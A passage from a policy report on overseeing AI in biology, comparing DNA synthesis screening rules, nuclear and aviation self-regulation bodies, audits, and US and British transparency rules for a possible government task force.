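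Under voluntary standards, suppliers that skip screening also keep a cost advantage. They include some American companies and many foreign ones, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The IGSC can't fine a company that never joined. The funding condition shifts some business back to suppliers that screen, but a supplier that sells only to private customers can ignore it. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding.

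Defenders of voluntary standards reasonably reply that there was no law to choose instead. The IGSC's members agreed to a common protocol in 2009, and the American funding condition won't be in full force until 2027. In the meantime, companies that screened had at least some chance of stopping a dangerous order. They also worked out how to check a sequence without holding up every vaccine laboratory. The new policy relies on their methods, including the IGSC protocol's requirement to keep records for eight years. If the government had regulated in 2009, it would have had much less experience to draw on and might have written a bad rule that was hard to repeal.

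That reply shows that voluntary standards were worth having, but not that they are enough, and the companies that follow them no longer claim they are. Gammack describes the system as useful but largely based on trust, and wants Congress to make screening compulsory. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of the AI companies signed the June open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The manufacturers' position is partly self-interested, because a law would impose the same costs on their cheaper rivals. The public would benefit from that too, as long as the law didn't make certificates so expensive that only the largest companies could get them.

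Such a bill is before Congress. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, is also a sponsor. It would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and set up a testing programme at NIST for biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill also provides for audits and adversarial testing, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

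Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the next Congress to merge them into one law that covers every supplier and machine maker selling to American or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules. Even if the next Congress passed the law in its first few months, suppliers that serve only private customers might not have to screen orders until 2028.

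## Why members comply: lessons from nuclear power and aviation

Voluntary standards have left large gaps in DNA screening, but two other American industries have done better. Every utility with a nuclear power plant belongs to a private body that inspects it more closely than the government does, and airlines have adopted more than a hundred safety measures they helped choose. Both industries also answer to regulators with real powers, so it is hard to say how much the voluntary arrangements achieved by themselves.

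### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation. Little radiation escaped, but one company's accident hurt the whole industry. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, counts 100 new plants cancelled afterwards, though high costs and weak demand had already begun to deter buyers.

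Industry leaders set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in less than six months. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, describes how they came to see that the worst-run plant in the country could ruin them all. This fear gave them a reason to police one another, but also a reason to keep quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the evidence began to embarrass both sides, and other plant owners pressed them to settle, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

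INPO visits each plant about every two years with a team of 15 to 20 people, some of whom run reactors for other companies. They watch the control-room crew handle a simulated emergency and look at maintenance, training and management. They compare the plant with standards that INPO wrote with the industry's help, which often go beyond the law. The company receives a written report and commits to specific corrections, which the next team checks. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that the industry lent it more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006.

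At the end of a visit, the team meets the company's chief executive privately and grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that chief executives also see the plants ranked from best to worst, in a closed session at INPO's annual conference for senior executives. Because their peers see the ranking, even chief executives who know little about reactors will want to avoid coming last.

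If a company refuses to act, INPO can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though by 2007 it had never needed to. Trout, citing Rees, says that INPO also got two top executives of a plant owner fired by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

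Suspension from INPO would be a serious threat because it would make insurance hard to get. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, requires them to be INPO members and considers INPO's reports when it sets premiums. Since the policyholders' money pays the claims, each has a reason to want the others inspected. Trout thinks mutual insurers handle this kind of shared problem better than conventional ones, and points out that Three Mile Island had liability cover from a conventional insurer when it melted down. A single accident is weak evidence for that, and he admits that nobody can tell how many accidents that insurer prevented.

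INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, so managers can admit faults without publicity. Members also agree not to use what they learn for commercial advantage. But if INPO finds a defect that the law requires a company to report, it must make sure the NRC is told. INPO also encourages plants to let NRC staff read their evaluations on site. It does not lobby for nuclear power, which helps it criticise its members without seeming to do their public relations.

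### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing?

In the early 1980s, a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have made by running at full power all year, and shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. INPO reports that workers' collective radiation dose and industrial accident rate had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

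Few people doubt that the plants improved, but it is hard to establish how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined and there are no American plants outside it to compare with. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output to INPO's work. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO had made today's performance possible. Jeff Place of INPO, however, gives the utilities' staff "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

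Two other changes probably helped. After the accident, the NRC ordered plants to improve their control rooms, training and emergency plans. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and larger companies bought up reactors. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked these market changes to a 10% rise in operating performance. Some of the gain would therefore have come without INPO, which often asked for changes that also made plants money. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

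Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001, NRC inspectors were worried enough about corrosion to draft an emergency shutdown order, but senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances. Workers later found a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel, as SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* recounts. INPO afterwards gave safety culture more weight in its evaluations.

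Critics had long argued that the government relied too much on the industry. Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The argument has returned because Nieh has justified a plan for fewer NRC inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Cutting inspections could weaken that culture if it depends partly on fear of the NRC.

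### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997, killing 841 people. A White House commission responded with a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. In 1997 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), with one chair from each side. Its members included airlines, Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, and unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. According to an FAA analyst who took part, they sent people senior enough to commit their organisations to specific actions (AeroSafety World, 2007).

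CAST started with the deadliest kinds of accident, including crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. An analysis team studied ten of these, wrote out the events that led to each one and asked what might have prevented it. It found 106 possible measures and scored them for effectiveness. A second team then considered whether each measure was technically possible, affordable and quick to introduce, and whether it would need a lengthy change in regulations. The best measures became eight projects, with plans that set out who would do what, by when and at what cost.

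A permanent team compared projects across all kinds of accident. It weighted past accidents by severity and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of each one. Suppose severity is the share of people on board who were killed, and a cockpit alarm would have had a 70% chance of preventing a crash that killed everyone and a 10% chance of preventing one that killed a fifth. The alarm's score would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.72, where 1 is equivalent to preventing one crash that killed everyone on board. If only half the fleet had the alarm, its score would be about half that.

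Members had completed 40 of their 65 projects by October 2007. CAST estimated the cost at $540 million over 13 years and expected savings of more than $670 million a year from avoided accidents. If those estimates were roughly right, airlines had a good commercial reason to take part.

As accidents became rarer, CAST had to learn from smaller failures. Airlines gave incident data to a shared FAA programme, which by 2018 covered operators responsible for 99% of American commercial airline operations. The data showed, for example, that ground-proximity alarms sometimes went off when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to ignore them. CAST developed two measures to reduce false alarms, and pilots then reported fewer.

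People are more willing to report mistakes when they don't expect to be punished. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew that landed on a taxiway by mistake and reported it voluntarily. Because they talked freely, investigators learned that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. The FAA still punishes recklessness, and it can close an airline that will not follow the law.

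CAST's measures were also not entirely voluntary. FAA inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and may watch it more closely if it hasn't. The FAA also required airliners to have ground-warning systems by 2005.

### What the 83% figure measures

According to the FAA, the fatality risk of US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Fatality risk is a person's chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. To calculate it, analysts add up the share of people on board who died in each accident and divide by the number of flights. An accident that kills half the people on board counts as 0.5. *Fatality Risk Overview*, from the UN aviation agency ICAO, gives a total of 43.9 for about 118 million departures from 1987 to 2000, which is equivalent to one flight with no survivors in every 2.7 million.

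The White House commission had defined its goal differently, as an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents from the 1994 to 1996 level (Duke 2003, *Safer Skies*). Those were bad years, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The *AeroSafety World* article gives a reduction of 73% rather than 83%, but the 73% was CAST's estimate of what its projects had achieved, based on their expected effects.

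Later data support the claim of a large fall, but its size depends on the measure. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) report *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents, with deaths equivalent to losing everyone on 13.9 full aircraft. That rate fell 81%, from 3.1 full aircraft a year in the earlier period to about 0.6. The number of fatal or aircraft-destroying accidents fell only by about half, from 5.5 a year to 2.8. (The periods overlap by a year, and these figures don't adjust for changes in the number of flights.) The later accidents killed a much smaller share of the people on board. CAST's focus on the deadliest crashes could explain that, as could sturdier cabins.

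The FAA credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities as well as CAST. Ground-warning systems alone may explain a good part of the fall, since AeroSafety World (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working system had ever had the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. Flying was also becoming safer worldwide. MIT News gives one death per 1.3 million passenger boardings in 1988–1997 and one per 2.7 million in the following decade, a fall of about half. The American improvement looks considerably faster, but the two measures differ, and other countries adopted some of CAST's ideas.

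The American figures also exclude the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people on foreign airlines after the FAA had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the aircraft. Collecting data also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that records already showed thousands of occasions when planes and helicopters had come too close there. CAST has since become part of a broader U.S. Aviation Safety Team, which is meant to improve coordination and reduce duplication, according to Commercial UAV News.

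### Would the same pressures work on AI in biology?

Other industries have tried to borrow from INPO. Claims Journal (2010) reported that a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, and that the commission's co-chairman wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation. The oil industry then set up a safety centre inside its own lobbying organisation, which gave up one of INPO's main advantages, its separation from lobbying.

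INPO had 27 members in 2007, few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room. There are even fewer leading American AI companies. However, they compete hard for customers, whereas most electric utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and could often pass the cost of safety on to their customers. CAST's airlines did compete, so competitors can cooperate on safety. A bigger difficulty is that an AI equivalent would not include Chinese developers of open-weight models.

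Makers of biological design tools are probably too numerous and scattered to form a club. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) warns that new actors are gaining biological capabilities that only state programmes used to have. Even INPO has trouble getting newcomers to join. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers.

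Frontier AI companies share a reputation to some extent. Trout expects a disaster at one of them to damage the others, as Three Mile Island damaged other nuclear operators. He also sees a temptation to cut corners, because a company that does so keeps the savings while its rivals suffer part of the damage. The Frontier Model Forum could help its members police one another, but he thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. A professor who publishes a protein model has much less reason to worry about other developers' tools. A disaster might lead funders to restrict the whole field, but investigators might never learn which tool the attacker had used.

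AI companies can learn from many small failures, such as users who trick a model into answering a dangerous question, or filters that someone forgot to switch on. DNA manufacturers can learn from suspicious orders, but the developer of a downloadable design tool usually can't see how it is used after release. Even the data that companies do have would be harder to interpret than an airline's. Engineers know how an unplanned shutdown can develop into a reactor accident, but nobody knows how often a bypassed filter brings someone closer to a weapon. Unlike aviation hazards such as mountains, attackers also change their methods when defences improve. CAST's historical risk figures excluded deliberate attacks, the kind of harm that biosecurity specialists fear most.

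The lack of a measurable outcome may be the most serious obstacle. CAST could see whether fewer passengers died. For a biological task force, the number of AI-assisted attacks may well be zero whether or not it does its job, so it would have to track substitutes, such as how often testers get past a safeguard, how quickly the company fixes it and how many legitimate scientists the fix blocks. Companies could improve these scores without making anyone safer, especially if they knew the tests in advance. INPO partly avoids this problem by letting experienced evaluators use their judgement, but AI companies have few people with comparable experience of biological misuse, because there has been little of it.

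The last condition is a regulator that can step in if self-regulation fails. Trout's earlier article, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), lists a constant threat of regulatory action among the things that made nuclear self-regulation work, along with peer pressure and fragile public trust. Companies may also hold back if they don't know how they will be regulated. An adviser to the reactor start-up Aalo Atomics told Camacho that it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. In AI, the European Union can now fine developers of the largest models, but American companies don't need a licence, so no agency can revoke one. Few design tools come under the new AI laws, so public funders are the closest thing their makers have to a regulator.

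### Insurance and outside audits

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI systems in use and rates pure self-regulation the weakest, mainly because it has no trusted outsider to verify what companies say. That rating depends partly on the paper's definition of self-regulation, which excludes schemes with independent auditors or accredited laboratories. It still suggests looking for someone outside the companies who can check their claims.

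An insurer could do this, as NEIL does. Trout wants governments to require AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual that they own together. He works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research. The market isn't moving that way by itself, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that insurers were retreating from AI because they feared multibillion-dollar claims. An engineered pandemic could cost far more than any mutual could pay, so such a policy would be useful mainly for the inspections that came with it. It would do little about free design tools, whose makers have no revenue to pay premiums.

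Audits can be arranged without an insurer. Illinois is due to require outside audits from 2028, while the White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor. The choice of auditor can make a large difference. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

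An auditor can't measure an AI company's biological risk the way a meter measures pollution. She could still check whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether it tested the version it released and whether its filters were on for every group of users. Checking the filters could have exposed Anthropic's 11-month lapse much sooner.

An audit also puts little pressure on a company if a bad result has no consequences. INPO's grades matter because chief executives see one another's rankings, an insurer reads the reports and the NRC can close a plant. A task force could create some of the same pressure by assigning the auditors itself, showing each chief executive the other companies' results and telling a regulator about any serious fault a company refused to fix. The companies might accept the first two steps voluntarily, but the third would need a regulator with the power to act.

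A full audit would be excessive for a university group with a design tool and no compliance budget. A public funder could instead pay an outside biologist to review the riskiest tools before release, and withhold part of the grant until the developers had answered the biologist's concerns.

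## Openness, answerability and survival

INPO ranks nuclear plants privately and does not publish the list. A government task force on AI in biology would also have reasons to meet in private, but it would be spending public money to address a danger to everyone. Outsiders could reasonably ask whether they can see what it does, whether anyone can make it explain itself, and whether it will outlast the government that created it. A body can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. For example, one American council on infrastructure met largely in private and lasted 19 years, while a board that published blunt reports on cyberattacks lost its members after less than three years.

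### What American law requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, after advisory groups had multiplied and it had become hard to tell what they did. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, quote a Senate report's warning that, without public scrutiny, these groups could exert "subjective influence not in the public interest". Stuessy and Marchsteiner count 1,021 committees under the Act in fiscal year 2023. The Act generally applies to groups, including those called task forces, that the president or an agency sets up or controls to get their joint advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee.

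The General Services Administration, which administers the Act, shortened its rules in December 2025 as part of the president's deregulation drive. The main duties survived, as eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) shows:

| Duty | What the rules require | What it would mean for a task force on AI in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | A public statement of the group's aims, duties, cost and the official it advises, before it first meets | Congress would know its remit from the start |
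| Balance | A fair balance of viewpoints, given the group's job | AI developers could not take all the seats |
| Open meetings | Normally seven days' public notice, and written reasons for closing a meeting | The agency could close a session on toxins, but would struggle to justify closing one on how to vet universities |
| Records | Detailed minutes, even of closed meetings, and public access to papers unless an exemption applies | Outsiders could read much of the evidence without a freedom of information request |
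| Renewal | An end after two years, unless the government renews the group or a statute sets another term | Officials would have to decide regularly whether it was still useful |

The Act places far fewer requirements on what officials do with the advice. They make the decision and usually don't have to respond to the committee. But when a committee that advises the president submits a public report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what became of the recommendations. A president can apparently avoid this by keeping the report private.

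It is unclear whether the Act covers President Trump's Super Intelligence Force. The Act exempts groups made up entirely of federal employees. In 2005 a federal appeals court applied that exemption to a task force led by Vice-President Dick Cheney. All its official members worked for the government, but critics suspected that energy lobbyists had effectively been members too. The court held that outsiders would count as members only if they had a vote or a veto. David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice could therefore attend every meeting of the new force without bringing it under the Act, as long as they had no vote or veto.

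The director of national intelligence, who leads the force, can also exempt his own office's advisory committees on national security grounds. That exemption may not apply to the force, because the president created it.

### How working groups escape

A subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee is normally exempt from the Act's requirements. Stuessy and Marchsteiner trace this rule to 2001, when the General Services Administration responded to complaints that its earlier guidance was unclear. A subcommittee loses its exemption from the open-meeting requirements if it advises an official directly, or if the parent committee adopts its advice without further deliberation.

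Suppose a task force asks eight experts whether a new design tool needs managed access. They meet privately for three months and recommend that it does. The experts never have to announce a meeting or admit an outsider if the task force then questions them in public for an afternoon and votes. But if it approves their draft in ten minutes, their meetings should have been open from the start. By then it is too late for anyone to attend, and officials can usually cite a few questions as evidence that the task force deliberated.

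Older guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) cautioned agencies against excluding the public from meetings where a subcommittee develops advice. The shortened regulation omits this caution, although the General Services Administration said it would move some of the deleted material into non-binding guidance.

Dybul's technical working groups would fit this exemption. The arrangement has advantages in biology, since the experts can discuss a dangerous sequence in private while the task force debates the conclusion in public. But the experts also decide which tools to examine and how to score them, and those choices can determine the result before the public meeting begins. The task force could publish each group's question, its members' names and interests, and any dissent without revealing anything dangerous.

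### Companies that advise on their own export controls

The US Commerce Department has long used technical advisory committees to help decide which products need an export licence. Each committee covers a field, such as materials or information systems, and many of its members work for companies that make those products. The department needs their help because export controls have to specify technical limits. If a limit covers a machine that foreign companies already sell freely, American manufacturers lose business and the buyer gets the machine anyway. The manufacturers are likely to know what their foreign rivals sell, but they also profit if the department sets a loose limit.

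The Federal Advisory Committee Act governs these committees, and their meetings are often partly closed. The materials committee has typically heard reports from its working groups, including one on biology, in an open session and then asked the public to leave. Members need security clearances for the closed part. One reason for secrecy is that buyers who learned of a planned control could stock up before it took effect. Members are supposed to keep such plans to themselves, but a small company without a seat has to trust that a larger competitor's employee on the committee won't share them.

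The department already controls some products relevant to AI in biology. In 2021 it began requiring licences to export certain software for machines that make DNA. The makers of those machines know best which functions matter, so a committee without them could easily control the wrong ones.

The agenda and the final rule show outsiders what the committee discussed and what the department decided, but not whether a company privately persuaded the department to weaken a limit. An agency could make such influence easier to judge by publishing, with each rule, a list of the members whose employers sell the affected product and a general account of the advice they gave.

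### The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council

The Department of Homeland Security went further with the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which it created in 2006 to bring officials together with the companies that run power, water and telecommunications networks. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, the department exempted the council from requirements such as open meetings so that companies would talk candidly about cyber risks.

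In March 2025 the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, ended the council. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, the companies felt blindsided, and many lost access to government intelligence and support. FDD reports that the oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until the department restored legal protections.

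About 16 months later, on 1 July 2026, the department announced a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It has councils for individual sectors, cross-sector threats, industry and regions. CISA manages it and appoints the members. As with its predecessor, the department has exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

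The new body looks no more durable than the old one. Its initial term is two years, which the secretary may extend, according to ExecutiveGov. It also lacks the liability protections that had made companies confident enough to share information through the old council, according to Smart Cities Dive.

The old council's secrecy probably left it with few defenders among the public, but its members included powerful companies that wanted it back. CyberScoop's source said Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, sympathised with their complaints. If a government closed a biological task force, it might be less likely to return. AI companies could still call the White House, but a university group that had used the task force to warn officials about a design tool probably couldn't.

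### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major cyber incidents, much as aviation investigators examine crashes. The board began work in 2022 with members from government and the private sector. It reviewed the Log4j flaw, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the 2023 theft of emails from Microsoft's customers.

In the Microsoft case, hackers linked to China obtained one of the company's digital signing keys, used it to forge credentials for email accounts, and read the messages of the commerce secretary and others. In a report the government published in April 2024, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The board also revealed that Microsoft had published a likely explanation for the loss of the key, later realised it had no evidence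 for that explanation, and then left it uncorrected for months until the board had asked about it repeatedly.

That report made Microsoft answer for its conduct. Two months later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee that the company accepted responsibility and was acting on every recommendation addressed to it. No law required Microsoft to follow the recommendations, but it sold a great deal of software to the government that was criticising it.

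The board could not subpoena documents, so Microsoft could have refused to answer its questions. The Department of Homeland Security had asked Congress for limited subpoena power, but Congress did not grant it. A biological review board would have the same difficulty if, for instance, Anthropic's lawyers objected to a request to examine the conversations that the company's filters missed during their 11-month lapse.

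The board's members also had conflicts of interest. Several worked for technology or security companies, and the deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was an executive at Google, one of Microsoft's main competitors. She recused herself from the Microsoft inquiry, but witnesses at a Senate hearing in January 2024 still questioned whether part-time members with industry jobs could be independent. The board was also hard to hold to its instructions. Biden's order had told it to start with the SolarWinds attack on federal agencies, but it studied Log4j instead.

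On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees. In a memo, he gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies.

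Dismissed members could apply to return, but they took much of the board's experience with them. One told Axios that it had taken a few years to work out how to run an investigation. Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected any successors to start the Salt Typhoon inquiry from scratch, even with the old interview notes.

A former adviser to the Department of Homeland Security argued in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that dismissing everyone at once was guaranteed to produce committees that told the administration what it wanted to hear. That is a real risk but not a certainty, since a new government may appoint good people. The rules allow mass dismissals because whoever appoints members can normally remove them at will. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the government's vaccine advisory committee and chose replacements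 including several critics of vaccines. The committee kept its name and legal role, but its advice soon changed.

In November 2026 members of both parties proposed a bill to create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A statute would give the board a firmer legal basis than Biden's order did. Like the DNA screening bills, this bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

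### How Britain does it

Britain's equivalents are often not set up by statute. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and the minister in charge answers to Parliament for it. Select committees, groups of legislators that examine a subject or department, can also question its staff and publish what they learn. The government normally replies to a committee's report within about two months.

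The institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024, although ministers later renamed it and narrowed its remit. Its American counterpart also survived a change of party, but has since lost its permanent leadership and stopped publishing research. The British institute had support from both parties, which for a while can give a body much of the protection a statute would. A minister could still close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

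Parliamentary questioning can reveal a lot about a small body. *Corrected oral evidence* (2024) records an April 2024 session in which the House of Lords' Science and Technology Committee heard from two members of the new Biosecurity Leadership Council, which connects British officials with outside experts. Baroness Willis asked them whether the council was effective and what it had done to make the country safer.

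Piers Millett, who runs the screening non-profit IBBIS, said the council gave scientists an informal way to raise concerns with the government. Before that, they could call an anonymous police line, but few would do so just because another researcher was asking awkward questions. He added that the council had advised on screening DNA orders. Sophie Rose, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, praised the government's biosecurity strategy but wanted specific milestones. Neither cited measured results, which is understandable because the council had only just started.

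The hearing also made a possible conflict of interest public. Millett was advising the government on screening while IBBIS prepared to launch its own screening software the following week. This is a mild example, because he mentioned both facts himself and the software is free, but a council that met only in private would have given the public no chance to notice it.

Millett also warned that British funds for working with foreign scientists to prevent the misuse of biology had "basically disappeared" between two biosecurity strategies, before some money returned. The Conservatives were in power throughout, so a programme can lapse without a change of government, just because nobody puts it in the next plan.

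### Scrutiny without the dangerous details

Secrecy is easiest to defend when a detail would help an attacker, such as the sequence of a redesigned toxin or the prompt that got past a model's filter. Governments can also keep secret the standard that models are tested against. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the National Security Agency and CISA to develop a classified test for identifying AI models with advanced cyber capabilities, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, which limits the harm if the test is bad. But independent researchers can't check whether the test measures the right thing, and a classified test for biology would have the same problem.

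A task force could publish a lot about its work, including its budget, its members' interests, its votes and whether officials followed its advice, without creating an information hazard. It would need someone trustworthy to review the rest on the public's behalf.

Legislators with access to classified information could read the task force's full reports and question its members, but they might not understand the reports. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller complained in a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff about a secret surveillance programme. A legislator reading about protein design would need help from a biologist with a security clearance.

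Members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee see secret material, but the prime minister must clear the committee's reports before publication. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, and the public saw it the following July, after a general election. For a task force, the law could set a deadline for the government to clear the legislators' report. Briefing legislators in closed session every three months would take the task force's experts only a few days a year.

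An inspector could compare the public and secret versions of a test result after the task force had acted, so urgent decisions wouldn't have to wait for her. But a government may remove her. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the legally required notice. Letting the inspector report directly to legislators would at least make it harder to suppress findings she had already made.

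**Delayed publication** lets people speak freely in meetings that the public can scrutinize later. The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared discussions before and after members learned in 1993 that the public would see the transcripts. Members seemed to prepare better afterward but also to conform more, and the researchers judged that the benefit was larger. Delayed publication would slow a task force little, since it can act before it publishes.

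Records about biology are harder to release after a delay than records about interest rates, because the recipe for a toxin is just as dangerous five years later. Software flaws, by contrast, usually become safer to discuss once people install the fix. A task force could set a release date for each record and remove only the details that are still dangerous by then, with the inspector checking the cuts.

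Publishing reasons for rejecting advice would help most with the old problem of unanswered reports. American law already requires the transportation secretary to reply to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board within 90 days and explain any refusal. Officials can still send a bland reply, but the board publicly marks the replies it considers unacceptable. This requirement needn't delay action, because an agency can adopt a recommendation the day it arrives and reply later.

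A statute with fixed terms is a body's strongest protection against a new government that wants to abolish it. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that an executive order can't terminate a committee that Congress created by law. In 2019, President Trump ordered agencies to close at least a third of the committees they had set up at their own discretion, but the order didn't cover those required by statute.

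But a government can disable a body without abolishing it. A statutory committee can't do business without a current charter, so an administration could stop its work by not completing the charter paperwork. Fixed terms may not protect members either. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a statutory watchdog whose members serve six-year terms, and left it without a quorum. A law for a biological task force could stagger members' terms, limit the grounds for dismissal and keep the existing charter valid until officials approved a new one. Courts might not uphold the limits on dismissal, particularly if the task force had the power to enforce its decisions.

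Legislation is also slow to pass and amend, and a law that listed today's dangerous capabilities would soon be out of date. Congress could put the appointments, funding and reporting duties into law and leave the list of topics to the charter, which officials can revise. The government could start the task force by executive order while waiting for the law, though the Cyber Safety Review Board started that way and Congress never put it into law.

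These duties would take staff time, and a small task force could spend too much of it on paperwork. But they should delay urgent work only modestly. Seven days' notice of a meeting is short even given how fast AI develops, and American rules allow less notice in exceptional circumstances. If testers discovered on a Friday that a model could redesign a toxin to evade screening, officials could warn DNA manufacturers that afternoon and explain the decision to the inspector on Monday.
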